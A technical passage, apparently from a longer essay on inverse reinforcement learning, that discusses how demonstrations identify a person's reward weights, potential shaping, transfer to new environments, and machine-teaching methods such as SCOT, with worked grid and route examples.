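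The replication therefore modestly supports the general idea that a person can teach a feature-matching robot more by taking a detour. It provides little evidence about the size of the benefit, because it tested a somewhat different rule under different conditions.

### One demonstration from a simulated teacher

One reviewer asked whether the advantage comes from allowing only one demonstration. Neither the paper nor the dissertation tests several demonstrations, so the question remains open.

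Whether extra demonstrations reduce the advantage of teaching probably depends on where they start. An expert who always starts in the middle of the map will keep driving to the same landmark. The robot becomes more certain about that landmark but learns nothing new about the rest of the map. An expert who starts from many different cells will sometimes be too far from the best landmark and will head for another one, which gives the robot much of the information that a single instructive route provides. With enough varied starts, the advantage of teaching should shrink. Teaching would still be useful where demonstrations take a lot of effort, such as when somebody has to steer the robot by hand.

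Another reviewer objected to the lack of an experiment with real data and wasn't convinced that the model would be useful in practice. Unlike any real person, the simulated person knows its own exact weights, which IRL algorithm the robot runs and what λ the robot assumes, and it can calculate the target features and search for the best route. The experiment therefore measures how much teaching could help under ideal conditions.

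It makes sense to start with a simulation because regret depends on the true reward, and experimenters can't directly observe a real person's θ. Chan and colleagues make this argument for their own simulations. If experimenters infer a person's reward from behaviour, any mistake they make about how people behave will also distort their estimate of the reward. They can avoid this by assigning participants a reward, but then they learn how well people teach a goal that somebody else gave them.

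The robot in the 2016 experiment also has a wrong model of the person, because it treats a deliberate lesson as a noisy attempt to earn reward. It still learns more from the lesson than from an expert's demonstration, because the simulated person knows how the robot will interpret the route and chooses it accordingly. Chan and colleagues found that when simulated people had biases that the robot mistook for random noise, the robot's inferences could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its prior. A real teacher with a mistaken idea of how the robot learns could produce results anywhere between these two, and neither experiment tested such a teacher.

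Apart from the students' coursework, nobody else seems to have published tests of the 2016 rule. Research on teaching IRL algorithms has continued with other methods. *Learner-aware Teaching* (2019) describes a learner that tries to match the teacher's features but whose own preferences restrict what it can do. In one example, a star is worth 1 and a plus sign 0.9, and the best policy is to collect only stars. When the teacher demonstrates this policy, the closest match available to the learner is a poor policy, and the learner would have earned more from a different demonstration. *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations* (2021) proposes a teacher for a maximum-entropy learner that sees many demonstrations in sequence. The teacher favours demonstrations that are easy for the teacher but still hard for the learner. *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*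 (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) considers a learner that doesn't know all the relevant features.

These methods support the premise that the best behaviour can be a poor demonstration, but they don't test the formula that trades reward against squared feature distance. *Showing versus Doing* also supports the premise without testing the formula. In that paper, a standard IRL algorithm learned better from real people's teaching trajectories than from their ordinary ones.

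## What matched features reveal about the true reward

A robot whose feature expectations match a person's may get the same reward as the person, predict the person's actions, or identify the person's reward function. Each of these claims needs different assumptions. Abbeel and Ng's guarantees cover only the claim about getting the same reward, but a robot that has to work in a new place usually needs to identify the reward function.

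### Earning, predicting and knowing

The robot can get the same expected reward as the person if the true reward is linear in the features and the environment lets the robot match the person's feature expectations. This holds whether the person is skilled, careless or choosing at random.

Sometimes the robot can't match the human's features. *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, by Paul Christiano, describes a video game in which the human player sometimes collects a star and the learning program can't. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm might then reward the program for collecting stars, because stars best separate its behaviour from the human's. The program could end up with very few points, even if it could have scored as high as the human. Christiano prefers to call the learned weights a classifier, since they only have to distinguish the human's behaviour from the program's.

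Prediction also requires a correct model of how the person chooses. In the three-route example, a person with weights (0.5, 0) and λ = 1 produces average feature counts of (1.32, 0.68) and takes the middle route 31% of the time. A second person who takes the (2, 0) route 66% of the time and the (0, 2) route otherwise has the same average but never takes the middle route. A robot that matches this average earns the same reward as either person, but the maximum-entropy model correctly predicts only the first person's choices.

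To know the reward, the robot must also be able to rule out all other weights that would produce the same behaviour.

| What the robot can do | What this requires |
|---|---|
| Earn what the person earns | A reward linear in known features, and an environment where the robot can match the person's feature expectations |
| Predict the person in the same environment | Enough demonstrations, and a correct model of how choices depend on reward |
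| Know the weights | Everything that prediction requires, a known λ, and features that vary enough with the person's choices to rule out other weights |

### The cone of weights behind an optimal demonstration

Suppose the robot assumes that the person chooses perfectly, and sees the route (2, 0). This route must earn at least as much as each of the others, so

2θ₁ ≥ θ₁ + θ₂ and 2θ₁ ≥ 2θ₂

Both inequalities reduce to θ₁ ≥ θ₂, which half of all possible weights satisfy. The true weights (0.5, 0) satisfy it, but so do (−1, −2), for a person who dislikes both landmarks, and (0, 0), for a person who doesn't care about anything.

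These weights form a cone, meaning that multiplying them by a positive number or adding two of them gives weights that also fit. Each route the person could have taken instead adds an inequality, which may narrow the cone. If the person could also have stayed in a far corner and collected (0, 0), choosing (2, 0) would show that θ₁ ≥ 0 as well, and the share of weights that fit would drop from a half to three eighths. All-zero weights would still fit, as they always do.

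The route (1, 1) is optimal only if θ₁ = θ₂, so a robot that assumes the route is optimal would narrow the possible weights to a line. But if a person with weights (0.5, 0) showed it this route, the robot would rule out their true weights.

Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if an optimal demonstrator shows every optimal action in every state, the robot learns enough to act optimally in the same environment. But the demonstrations don't always reveal how the person would rank the other policies, unless the environment has only one state and two actions. For example, with the corner available, (2, 0) is the best route under both the weights (0.5, 0) and the weights (0.5, −1). If somebody closes that route, a person with the first weights will take the middle route and a person with the second will stay in the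 corner.

### What noisy behaviour adds

If a person sometimes takes worse routes, the robot can infer how much worse those routes are. For example, if it assumes λ = 1 and observes average feature counts of (1.32, 0.68), it can conclude that θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.5. It still can't distinguish (0.5, 0) from (0.25, −0.25) or (−0.25, −0.75), because every route's feature counts sum to 2.

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this for linear rewards. They use the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from their best values. If actions have certain outcomes and every run starts in the same place, the Hessian is λ times the covariance matrix of the feature counts. In the example, this is

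| | Dock | Doorway |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | 0.59 | −0.59 |
| Doorway | −0.59 | 0.59 |

Multiplying this matrix by the direction (1, 1) gives zero, so raising both weights equally doesn't affect the fit. All the directions that the matrix maps to zero make up its null space. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that these are exactly the undetectable directions, and that they are the same for every θ. A designer can therefore find them by simulation before anyone gives a demonstration.

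Undetectable directions can easily arise by accident. Suppose a car has one feature for each lane and one for being off the road. At any time, exactly one of these features equals 1 and the others equal 0, so adding the same number to all of their weights raises the reward of all runs of the same length by the same amount.

When chance affects what happens, we can learn about the reward only from variation that comes from the person's choices. If the robot's wheels sometimes slip and carry it past the doorway, its closeness to the doorway will vary between runs. But if no choice makes a slip more or less likely, we can't learn from this variation whether the person likes the doorway.

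Apparent noise in people's choices also may not come from mistakes. Economists have long studied the same inference problem under the name dynamic discrete choice. In their standard model, each option has a passing appeal that the observer can't see, and people choose the best option at that moment. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that this model and the maximum-entropy one can produce identical behaviour, so no amount of data on choices can distinguish them.

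The difference matters for a robot meant to improve on the person's choices. In the example, the person's average reward from the features is 0.66, and a robot that always takes (2, 0) gets 1. If the person's other choices were mistakes, the robot has done better. But if each route also had a passing appeal of its own, the person's true average reward was 1.68, and the robot's fixed route is worth only 1.

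### When deployment offers a new option

Differences in the reward weights along undetectable directions are harmless as long as the robot chooses only among the routes the person had. The three routes earn 1, 0.5 and 0 under the weights (0.5, 0), and −0.5, −1 and −1.5 under (−0.25, −0.75). Both sets of weights rank the dock route first and the doorway route last, with the same gaps in reward between routes.

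Now suppose the robot can also stay in the corner and earn 0. With the first weights it should still go to the dock, but with the second it should stay. The demonstrations showed which landmark the person prefers but not whether either is worth visiting. If the person could have chosen the corner while teaching, someone with the first weights would have chosen it 16% of the time and someone with the second 46%, so the two cases would have looked different.

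When the evidence doesn't fully determine the weights, a robot that has to act must settle the rest some other way. If it fits the weights by following the gradient, the result depends on where it starts, because the gradient always points along (1, −1) and the sum of the weights never changes. Starting from (0, 0), it ends at (0.25, −0.25), but starting from (1, 1), it ends at (1.25, 0.75). If the robot then can't reach the dock and must choose between the doorway and the corner, the first estimate sends it to the corner and the second to the doorway, so the programmer's choice of starting point decides where it goes.

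The office supplies game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that making office supplies is worthwhile. Its feature counts are the same as those of the three routes, but its weights are θ and 1 − θ, which always sum to 1, so their difference determines both.

How much these limits matter depends on what the inferred reward is used for. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps model with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips. It improved the quality of recommended routes by 16% to 24%. Recommending a route doesn't require knowing whether the trip was worth making, so a route planner can ignore any weights that affect only that.

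Economists often need to predict how people would choose in situations nobody has faced yet. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the tax has varied too little to show directly what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated car buyers' preferences under the existing tax and simulated alternatives. In the simulations, lowering the car tax and raising the fuel tax made most Danes better off, increased revenue and reduced emissions. Matching buyers' existing behaviour would not have been enough to reach this conclusion.

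### Potential shaping

Someone who moves from A to B may like B or dislike A. Shehab, Tercan and Ozay (2025) use this example in *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* to illustrate a more general ambiguity, in which the robot can't separate the reward for an action from the value of the state it leads to.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, described this ambiguity exactly. They allow any reward that depends on the state and action, whether or not it is linear in some features. They also assume that the robot knows λ, the discount factor γ, the transition probabilities and the person's exact policy π. Even so, one can pick any function v that gives each state a number, and the reward

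R(s, a) = (1/λ) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over possible next states)

will produce that policy. On a grid with 100 cells and five actions, there are 500 rewards to find. The five probabilities in each cell sum to 1, so the policy supplies only 400 independent numbers. The remaining 100 are the values of v, one per cell.

Changing v changes the reward in a way called potential shaping. It doesn't affect behaviour because the changes cancel along a trajectory. Without chance events, the terms in v add up to

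v(s₀) − γv(s₁) + γ[v(s₁) − γv(s₂)] + γ²[v(s₂) − γv(s₃)] + … = v(s₀)

which depends only on where the robot started.

For example, suppose a person wanders the grid at random, and γ = 0.9. The simplest explanation is that the person doesn't care about anything. If v is 10 at the dock and 0 elsewhere, the formula also gives a reward of −9 for entering the dock, 1 for each step spent there and 10 for leaving. A person with this reward would have no reason to prefer one action to another either. If a robot started at the dock, leaving at once and staying forever would both be worth 10 to this person. But if somebody removed the penalty for entering, this person would want the robot to enter and leave repeatedly, while a person who doesn't care about anything would still have no preference.

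Extra assumptions can remove this freedom. Kang discusses one from the economists Magnac and Thesmar, who in 2002 assumed that the reward for one "anchor" action is known in every state. This supplies the missing number for each cell, but the result is only as reliable as the assumption.

A fixed deadline can also help. At the last step a person considers only the immediate reward, while at earlier steps the future matters too, so comparing their behaviour at different steps can separate immediate reward from future reward. Cao and colleagues prove that this determines the reward up to a constant if, for instance, actions have deterministic outcomes, the reward doesn't change over time, the reward for the final state is known, the person can stay put at the start, and there is at least one more step than it takes to reach the furthest state. On a 10-by-10 grid, starting beside the centre,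 that means at least 11 steps. But the robot would have to know the person's action probabilities in every cell at every step, which would take a huge number of demonstrations.

For the robot on the grid, the assumption of a linear reward removes most of this ambiguity. The reward R(s) = θ·φ(s) depends only on the robot's current cell. Potential shaping preserves this only if v is the same in every cell the robot can reach in one step. Since the robot can stay or move to any neighbouring cell, v must be the same everywhere, so shaping can only add a constant to the reward. A weighted sum of closeness to three separate landmarks is the same in every cell only if all the weights are zero. With a correct model and unlimited data, the robot could therefore learn all three weights. The three-route example is ambiguous because it offers so few routes.

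### The same reward in a changed environment

Skalse and Abate show that if a person is noisy in the way the robot assumes, the remaining ambiguity is harmless in the same environment, because all the rewards that fit rank every policy in the same order.

This guarantee disappears if the transition probabilities change in even one state, or if the discount factor changes in an environment where actions matter. For unrestricted rewards, Skalse and Abate prove that after any such change, however small, a reward that fits the demonstrations perfectly can be as far from the true one as their measure allows.

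Suppose a robot's wheel sometimes slips, so a move north succeeds 90% of the time and otherwise takes the robot east. If we add x to the reward for arriving north and subtract 9x from the reward for slipping east, the average reward for trying to go north changes by 0.9x − 0.9x = 0, so the person behaves as before. If a mechanic then reduces the chance of slipping from 10% to 9%, the average changes by 0.91x − 0.81x = 0.1x. Since x can be any number, this one-point repair can make the error in the average reward arbitrarily large.

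A worst-case theorem doesn't imply that real transfers usually fail. This example depends on a reward for one particular transition that the demonstrations never test separately. A reward built from three landmark features must reward a cell equally however the robot gets there, and the person's choices elsewhere would reveal a very large x. But this protection depends on the list of features being right. Demonstrations from several environments can also rule out many of these rewards.

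### How quickly the error falls

In practice, the robot sees a limited number of demonstrations, n. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that once n is large enough, the squared error in the weights falls in proportion to 1/n. If actions have certain outcomes and the model is correct, the average is about

(θ̂ − θ)·H(θ̂ − θ) ≈ k / (λn)

where H is the Hessian and k is the number of weights, assuming that none of the directions is undetectable. They also prove that in this setting no other method can do much better.

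In the three-route example, one direction is detectable, so k = 1. The typical error in θ₁ − θ₂ is about 1.3/√n, or 0.13 after 100 demonstrations. Reducing it to 0.065 takes 400 demonstrations.

The error also depends on how noisy the person is. After 100 demonstrations, it is about 0.25 if λ = 0.5 and 0.06 if λ = 4. But with λ = 10, the person leaves the best route only about once in 150 runs, so half the time a robot that watches 100 runs will see only (2, 0). Its estimate will then grow indefinitely unless something limits the weights. This is why the theorem needs n to be large enough.

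The Hessian shrinks errors that hardly affect behaviour, so the left side of the formula can be small even when some of the weights are far off. Suppose λ = 1, and a landmark is so far away that the person's choices change the closeness count by only about 0.01 from run to run. Even if the robot knew all the other weights, it would need about a million demonstrations to learn the landmark's weight to within 0.1. In the three-route example, 170 are enough to learn the difference that accurately. A distant staircase may be detectable in theory, but collecting a million demonstrations is impractical.

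Predicting what the person will do is less demanding than identifying their true reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound on prediction error holds even if no weights describe the person correctly. In that case, there are no true weights for the robot to find, but its predictions still approach roughly the accuracy of the best weights available.

All these results assume that the demonstrations are independent samples of the person's usual behaviour. A teacher chooses demonstrations deliberately, so neither the 1/n rate nor the proof that no method can improve on it applies.

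### If a demonstration hit the target exactly

The teaching rule assumes that a robot that sees the target features φ_θ will infer θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't prove this, but for a maximum-entropy robot it follows from the derivatives that Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour calculate, provided that actions have deterministic outcomes, λ is above zero, and the demonstrations' average feature counts are exactly φ_θ.

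1. At any weights θ′, the gradient of the robot's log-likelihood is λ(φ_θ − φ_θ′). This is zero when θ′ = θ.
2. The log-likelihood is concave, so any point where the gradient is zero is a global maximum. The true weights therefore fit as well as any others.
3. If some other weights θ″ fit equally well, the log-likelihood must be flat all the way from θ to θ″. Its curvature along that line is −λ² times the variance of (θ″ − θ)·φ(τ), so this variance must be zero, which means that θ″ − θ is an undetectable direction.

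The robot therefore recovers θ up to undetectable directions. The teacher has to calculate the target with the robot's λ, but doesn't have to behave noisily.

Feature matching is difficult because one trajectory's feature totals have to match an average over many, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. The robot gives every route some probability, so the target average lies strictly between the extremes of the routes' counts. With one demonstration, the teacher can communicate only that the weights are equal, by showing (1, 1), or that they are infinitely far apart, by showing either of the other routes. If the teacher shows (2, 0) and (1, 1) once each, the robot infers a difference of 0.83. Getting close to the true difference of 0.5 takes a third demonstration.

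A long route can match the target feature counts more closely because it has time to visit several places in turn. Suppose the dock is three cells west of the start and the doorway three cells east, and each feature is 1 on its landmark's cell and 0 elsewhere. The person likes both landmarks equally, and the robot expects almost perfect behaviour. In a run of 20 steps, the robot expects the person to go straight to one landmark and stay for 18 time steps, so the target, averaged over the two choices, is (9, 9). A single route that visits both spends five time steps travelling between them, so its counts add up to at most 13, as in (7, 6). With 200 steps, the target is (99, 99), and one route can reach (97, 96). With eight steps, a route can't reach both landmarks.

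A teacher who gives many demonstrations can beat the 1/n rate. With 100 runs of the three routes, the teacher can bring the average count for the dock within 0.005 of any target. The error in the difference between the weights is then less than 0.01, compared with a typical error of 0.13 from 100 sampled runs. In this example, a careful teacher's squared error falls at least as fast as 1/n².

### Choosing among the rewards that remain

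Demonstrations usually fit several possible rewards, and most algorithms use a built-in rule to pick one for the robot to act on. Shehab and colleagues note, for example, that some choose the reward that makes the demonstrated policy beat the next-best alternative by the widest margin. For rewards that can change over time, they propose choosing the one that changes least often, or one that needs the fewest features. These rules help if the true reward is simple, but the demonstrations can't confirm that it is.

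Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose starting from what the robot will use the reward for. The robot calculates each possible action's worst-case loss across the rewards that still fit the evidence, then picks the action with the smallest. They call the chosen action's worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the evidence for that use.

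Suppose each weight is between −1 and 1, and the robot can't reach the dock. It must either take the doorway route, (0, 2), or stay in the corner. The table shows how often it should take the doorway route to limit its worst expected loss.

| What the robot has seen | Possible values of θ₂ | Probability of taking the doorway route | Worst expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
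| (2, 0) from a perfect expert | −1 to 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
| An average of (1.32, 0.68) from a person with λ = 1 | −1 to 0.5 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

For this job, the perfect expert's demonstration is no more useful than no demonstration. If the robot were instead choosing among the original three routes, either kind of demonstration would reduce the worst loss to zero, because (2, 0) is optimal under every remaining reward.

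The robot in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' theorem would act on the mean of its belief. If it starts with a uniform prior, its mean θ₂ after the expert demonstration is −1/3, so it stays in the corner. On average, this earns 1/3 more than flipping a coin, but its worst possible loss is 2 instead of 1. Which is better depends on how much the designers trust the prior, and Lazzati and Metelli assume there isn't one.

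When the task is to report a reward instead of choosing an action, the same approach can select a reward that the evidence has already ruled out. For example, if the only remaining possibilities are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the report with the smallest worst-case distance from the truth is (0.5, 0.5).

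## Choosing demonstrations and environments by the rewards they rule out

A person can also teach by choosing demonstrations that rule out as many wrong reward weights as possible, rather than aiming for the feature counts that the robot expects. Researchers call this machine teaching. Most of their work assumes that the robot expects a perfect expert, so the robot can treat every action it sees as proof that no other action would have been better.

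### An inequality for each rejected action

Suppose the person takes action a in state s when action b was also available. Let μ(s, a) be the feature expectations of taking a and then acting optimally. A perfect expert picks a only if it is worth at least as much as b:

θ·μ(s, a) ≥ θ·μ(s, b)

θ·[μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)] ≥ 0

The second line is a linear inequality on θ, so it rules out all weights on one side of a plane through the origin.

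Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work through an example on a grid with two rows and three columns. A run ends in the top left cell. The top middle cell is grey and the others are white, and the reward for each step depends only on the colour of the cell. From the top right cell, the direct route crosses the grey cell, and a detour through the bottom row avoids it. With γ = 0.9, these are the discounted feature counts:

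| Route from the top right | White | Grey |
|---|---|---|
| Detour | 4.095 | 0 |
| Direct | 1.81 | 0.9 |

If the person takes the detour, then 4.095 θ_white ≥ 1.81 θ_white + 0.9 θ_grey, which simplifies to

2.539 θ_white ≥ θ_grey

The run also shows that θ_white is at most zero, because someone who enjoyed white cells would never end the run. So the robot learns that a grey cell is at least two and a half times as bad as a white one.

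A run from the bottom middle cell reveals less, because the person chooses between two routes of equal length, one of which crosses the grey cell. Avoiding that cell shows only that θ_white ≥ θ_grey, which would also be true of someone who barely minds grey. If each weight lies between −1 and 1, this run is consistent with 12.5% of the possible weight pairs, and the run from the top right with 4.9%. The person drives optimally in both runs, so the difference comes only from the starting point.

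### Choosing where to start

In *Algorithmic and Human Teaching of Sequential Decision Tasks*, Cakmak and Lopes (2012) built an automatic teacher on this idea. The teacher always follows an optimal policy and chooses where each demonstration starts. To measure the robot's uncertainty, it draws random reward weights from a cube and computes the share that satisfies every inequality so far. It then picks the starting state whose demonstration would reduce this share the most, and repeats.

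Picking demonstrations one at a time can miss the best combination, but it removes at least 1 − 1/e, about 63%, of the volume of weights that the best combination of the same size would remove. This guarantee holds because a demonstration never removes more weights later in the sequence than it would have earlier.

Cakmak and Lopes tried the teacher on two small maps. The first had one goal and two kinds of terrain, and the second had two goals, either of which the robot could go to. The best starting points were those where the person had two nearly equal options, such as a cell from which they only just preferred a long route with a low penalty per step to a short route with a high one. With random starting points, the robot needed on average 16 times as many demonstrations to do equally well on the first map, and 8 times as many on the second.

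Eighty people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk were also asked to teach these tasks. They chose only the starting cell, and the program drew the best route from there. All of them knew that the aim was to be informative and that the best teacher would win $4. Forty of them got no further help, and only 5 of those gave an optimal set of demonstrations. One participant explained, "I tried to involve as many crossroads as possible". The other 40 received a short tip to show every kind of terrain and to start where the alternatives were also good, and 17 of them gave an optimal set.

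The next table shows the average share of possible weights that remained after the demonstrations.

| Task | Without the tip | With the tip | Optimal teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One goal, terrains cost the same | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| One goal, one terrain costs more | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.0006 |
| Two goals of equal value | 0.23 | 0.11 | 0.035 |
| Two goals, one worth twice as much | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.027 |

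When the tasks are analyzed separately, the tip made a statistically significant difference only in the second, but a rise from 5 to 17 optimal teachers is hard to attribute to chance. Even with the tip, people left the robot far more uncertain than necessary. Some assumed that the longest route would be the most informative. The study suggests that wanting to teach a robot isn't enough to teach it well, though these participants were beginners who each did one task, and experienced users may do better.

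### Covering every inequality

The volume of the remaining weights is a flawed measure of what the robot still has to learn. Suppose a person likes the dock and the doorway equally, and shows the robot the (2, 0) route and the (0, 2) route. The first gives θ₁ ≥ θ₂ and the second gives θ₂ ≥ θ₁, so the weights must be equal. The remaining weights form a line, which has no area. By Cakmak and Lopes's measure the robot's uncertainty is zero, although the robot can't tell whether the person likes both landmarks or hates both.

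Brown and Niekum point out this problem and two others. Estimating a volume by random sampling works badly when there are many features. A small remaining volume also doesn't guarantee that the robot will act well, so someone has to tune the stopping point for each environment.

Their alternative is to work out in advance exactly which inequalities the robot needs. Their algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), has four steps:

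1. Compute the person's best policy, and the feature expectations of each action in each state.
2. List every inequality that this policy implies, and drop those that follow from the others.
3. Simulate the policy from each possible start, and record which of the needed inequalities each run supplies.
4. Pick the run that supplies the most inequalities still missing, and repeat until none are missing.

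Steps 3 and 4 are an instance of set cover, the standard problem of covering a list of items with as few sets as possible. The robot is left with only the weights for which the person's whole policy is optimal. It will then act as well as the person from every starting point in that environment, unless it picks weights that create new ties between actions.

Brown and Niekum describe SCOT as a (1 − 1/e)-approximation to the smallest set of demonstrations. That figure normally describes how much a fixed number of demonstrations can cover. When greedy selection must cover all m inequalities, the usual guarantee is weaker. It allows up to 1 + ln m times the minimum number of demonstrations, or about four times the minimum for 20 inequalities.

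They compared the methods on 20 random 9-by-9 grids with eight features, where each demonstration was a single action in a single state.

| Method | Actions shown | Wrong actions afterwards | Lost reward | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volume, 100,000 samples | 5.2 | 31.4% | 1.539 | 9 minutes |
| Volume, 10 million samples | 8.5 | 18.6% | 0.555 | 2.9 hours |
| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.7% | 0.001 | 1 second |
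| Random choice | 17.7 | 10.1% | 0.015 | None |

The volume method did badly largely because it stopped too early, and the experiment doesn't compare it with SCOT at equal numbers of demonstrations. The last row is more surprising: the robot made many more mistakes after seeing randomly chosen actions than after seeing SCOT's demonstrations, but it lost very little reward. Careful selection helped much less here than on Cakmak and Lopes's maps, where random starts needed many times more demonstrations.

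### Elimination compared with the teaching rule

The teaching rule and these methods answer different questions, as the table shows.

| | Teaching rule | Cakmak and Lopes | Brown and Niekum |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person chooses | A route from a given start | Starting points for optimal runs | Starting points for optimal runs |
| What the choice optimizes | Reward minus a penalty for missing the target features | The volume of remaining weights | The number of demonstrations needed to teach the whole policy |
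| Does reward earned while teaching count? | Yes | No | No |
| What the robot assumes | A noisy person, with a known λ | A perfect expert | A perfect expert |

If the start is fixed and there is only one best route, as there often would be in the 2016 navigation experiment, a person who teaches by elimination has no choice of demonstration. The teaching rule could still recommend a detour, but a robot that assumes a perfect expert would misread it and might rule out the true weights. So the robot's model of the person determines which kind of teaching is safe.

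Teaching by elimination can require a bad starting point, though it never requires a bad route from there. On the two-row grid, suppose a white cell has a reward of −1 and a grey cell has a reward of −3. The informative run from the top right then has a return of −4.1, while the less informative run from the bottom middle has a return of −2.7. SCOT does not account for this difference, although Brown and Niekum say that one could easily penalize some demonstrations more than others. It also does not account for what the robot will do later, so it requires demonstrations to cover every inequality, including those that matter only in cells the robot will hardly ever visit.

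All these teachers need to know how the robot learns. Zayanov, Melo and Lopes (2023), in *Interactively Teaching an Inverse Reinforcement Learner with Limited Feedback*, study a teacher who can't see the learner's model or policy. The teacher picks a starting state, watches the learner act from there, and uses IRL to infer its current policy before choosing the next demonstration.

The robot can also choose the state from which the person gives a demonstration. Brown and Niekum used SCOT as a benchmark for robots that do this. On 100 random grids, the best strategy they tried performed nearly as well as SCOT. With that strategy, the robot requested a demonstration from the state where its loss could be largest under the rewards it still considered likely.

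### Why a second environment helps

SCOT's guarantee covers only the environment where the person teaches. In the three-route example, demonstrations in that environment can reveal only the difference between the weights, however many the person gives.

A second environment can provide the missing information about the weights. Suppose that on another floor the person can either take the (0, 2) route past the doorway or stay in a corner and collect (0, 0). A person with weights (0.5, 0) and λ = 1 chooses each option half the time, so the robot can infer that θ₂ = 0. It knows from the first floor that θ₁ − θ₂ = 0.5, so it can now work out the true weights, which it couldn't do from either floor alone.

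Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, prove a general version for linear rewards. They take the differences in feature counts between possible trajectories within each environment. If no combination of the first environment's differences can produce one of the second's, then some wrong weights fit everything the person could show in the first environment but not everything they could show in the second.

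The proof constructs such weights. On the first floor, all differences are multiples of (1, −1). The second floor adds the difference (0, 2), whose component perpendicular to (1, −1) is (1, 1). Subtracting (1, 1) from the true weights gives (−0.5, −1). A person with these weights would behave the same on the first floor, but on the second the doorway route would be worth −2, so they would nearly always stay in the corner.

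Larian and colleagues also sampled 200 layouts of a two-by-three grid and worked out which weights would remain after every possible optimal demonstration. Some layouts left only a thin wedge of weights and others a much larger region, so the choice of layout can matter more than the number of demonstrations.

### Counting the unknowns

*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives an exact test for two environments. The test assumes that two people share a reward function, that their behavior has the kind of noise modeled by maximum causal entropy IRL, and that the robot knows the exact probability of each person's actions in every state.

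With one person and an unrestricted reward, potential shaping leaves one free number per state. A second person in a different environment adds another free number per state but also adds equations, because the rewards inferred from the two environments must match for every state and action. With |S| states, there are 2|S| unknowns, and Rolland and colleagues prove that the robot can recover the reward up to a constant exactly when 2|S| − 1 of the equations are linearly independent.

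A reward that is linear in d features adds one unknown for each weight and one equation for each state and action. Each equation sets the reward equal to the weighted sum of its features. There are now 2|S| + d unknowns. If no choice of weights makes the reward the same everywhere, a rank of 2|S| + d is enough to recover the weights exactly. If some choice does, the robot can recover the reward only up to a constant, and the rank has to be 2|S| + d − 1.

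In a small example, the robot is either at the dock or away from it, and at each step it can stay or switch. The reward has three weights, for entering the dock, staying there and leaving it. Staying away earns nothing. With γ = 0.9, a person whose weights are all zero chooses at random, and so does a person with weights (−9, 1, 10), as in the earlier example of potential shaping.

Suppose the robot also watches a more impatient person with the same reward but γ = 0.5. If the weights are zero, this person chooses at random too. If they are (−9, 1, 10), entering gives a reward of −9, and the reward for leaving one step later is discounted to 5. With λ = 1, this person would enter the dock about 2% of the time instead of half the time, so the robot can tell the two rewards apart.

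Checking the rank gives the same answer. Two states, two people and three weights make 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 unknowns. If both people have γ = 0.9, the rank is 6, and the weights can still vary along the direction (−9, 1, 10). If one person has γ = 0.9 and the other has 0.5, the rank is 7 and the weights are fixed.

A second discount factor doesn't always help. For unrestricted rewards, people's actions must also have enough influence over where they end up. Rolland and colleagues give an example with three states and two actions, where switching actions only moves probability between two of the states. Two discount factors then give a rank of 4, but full recovery requires 5. On a grid of 100 cells, where the four moves lead to different places, either two discount factors or two levels of random slipping were enough.

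### What no number of environments can reveal

Some preferences can't be learned this way. Suppose someone decides each day whether to go out, and nothing they do affects the weather. If we add 10 to the reward of every action on rainy days, their choices stay the same, because they can't bring about more rainy days. Even if we watched people with this reward in many climates, we wouldn't learn whether they enjoy rain.

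Rolland and colleagues prove this for any variable that evolves independently of the actions and the rest of the state, such as wind or stock prices. Restricting the reward to a few features can solve the problem. In a standard economic model, a firm chooses how much to invest while its productivity changes randomly. With 400 states and two levels of volatility, the rank was 552, but identifying an unrestricted reward required 799. When Rolland and colleagues restricted the reward to three features (sales, remaining capital and new investment), the rank was 803, which is full rank (2 × 400 + 3).

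The restriction works because no combination of these features depends on productivity alone. If "it is raining" were one of the features in the weather example, its weight would still be impossible to learn.

A robot may not need to know the full reward. Rolland and colleagues also tested a grid with wind, varying the probabilities of the wind's direction between environments. After watching people in four such environments, the robot learned nothing more from a fifth. It still didn't know the true reward, but the reward it had inferred produced the right policy under any other distribution of wind. They prove that an inferred reward produces the right policy in a new environment whenever watching someone there wouldn't narrow the reward any further.

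These tests are difficult to apply to real data. Small errors in estimated transition probabilities can change a matrix's rank, so Rolland and colleagues also derive a version with a safety margin. Finding two people with identical rewards is harder, so the researchers suggest following one person whose environment changes over time. This seems more realistic, at least if the person's tastes change more slowly than their surroundings.

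### A learner that changes its partner's problem

A robot that works alongside a person can create new environments itself. *Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies repeated games in which both players act at the same time and share a reward that only the person knows. At the start of each episode, the robot commits to a policy, and the person sees it and chooses the best response.

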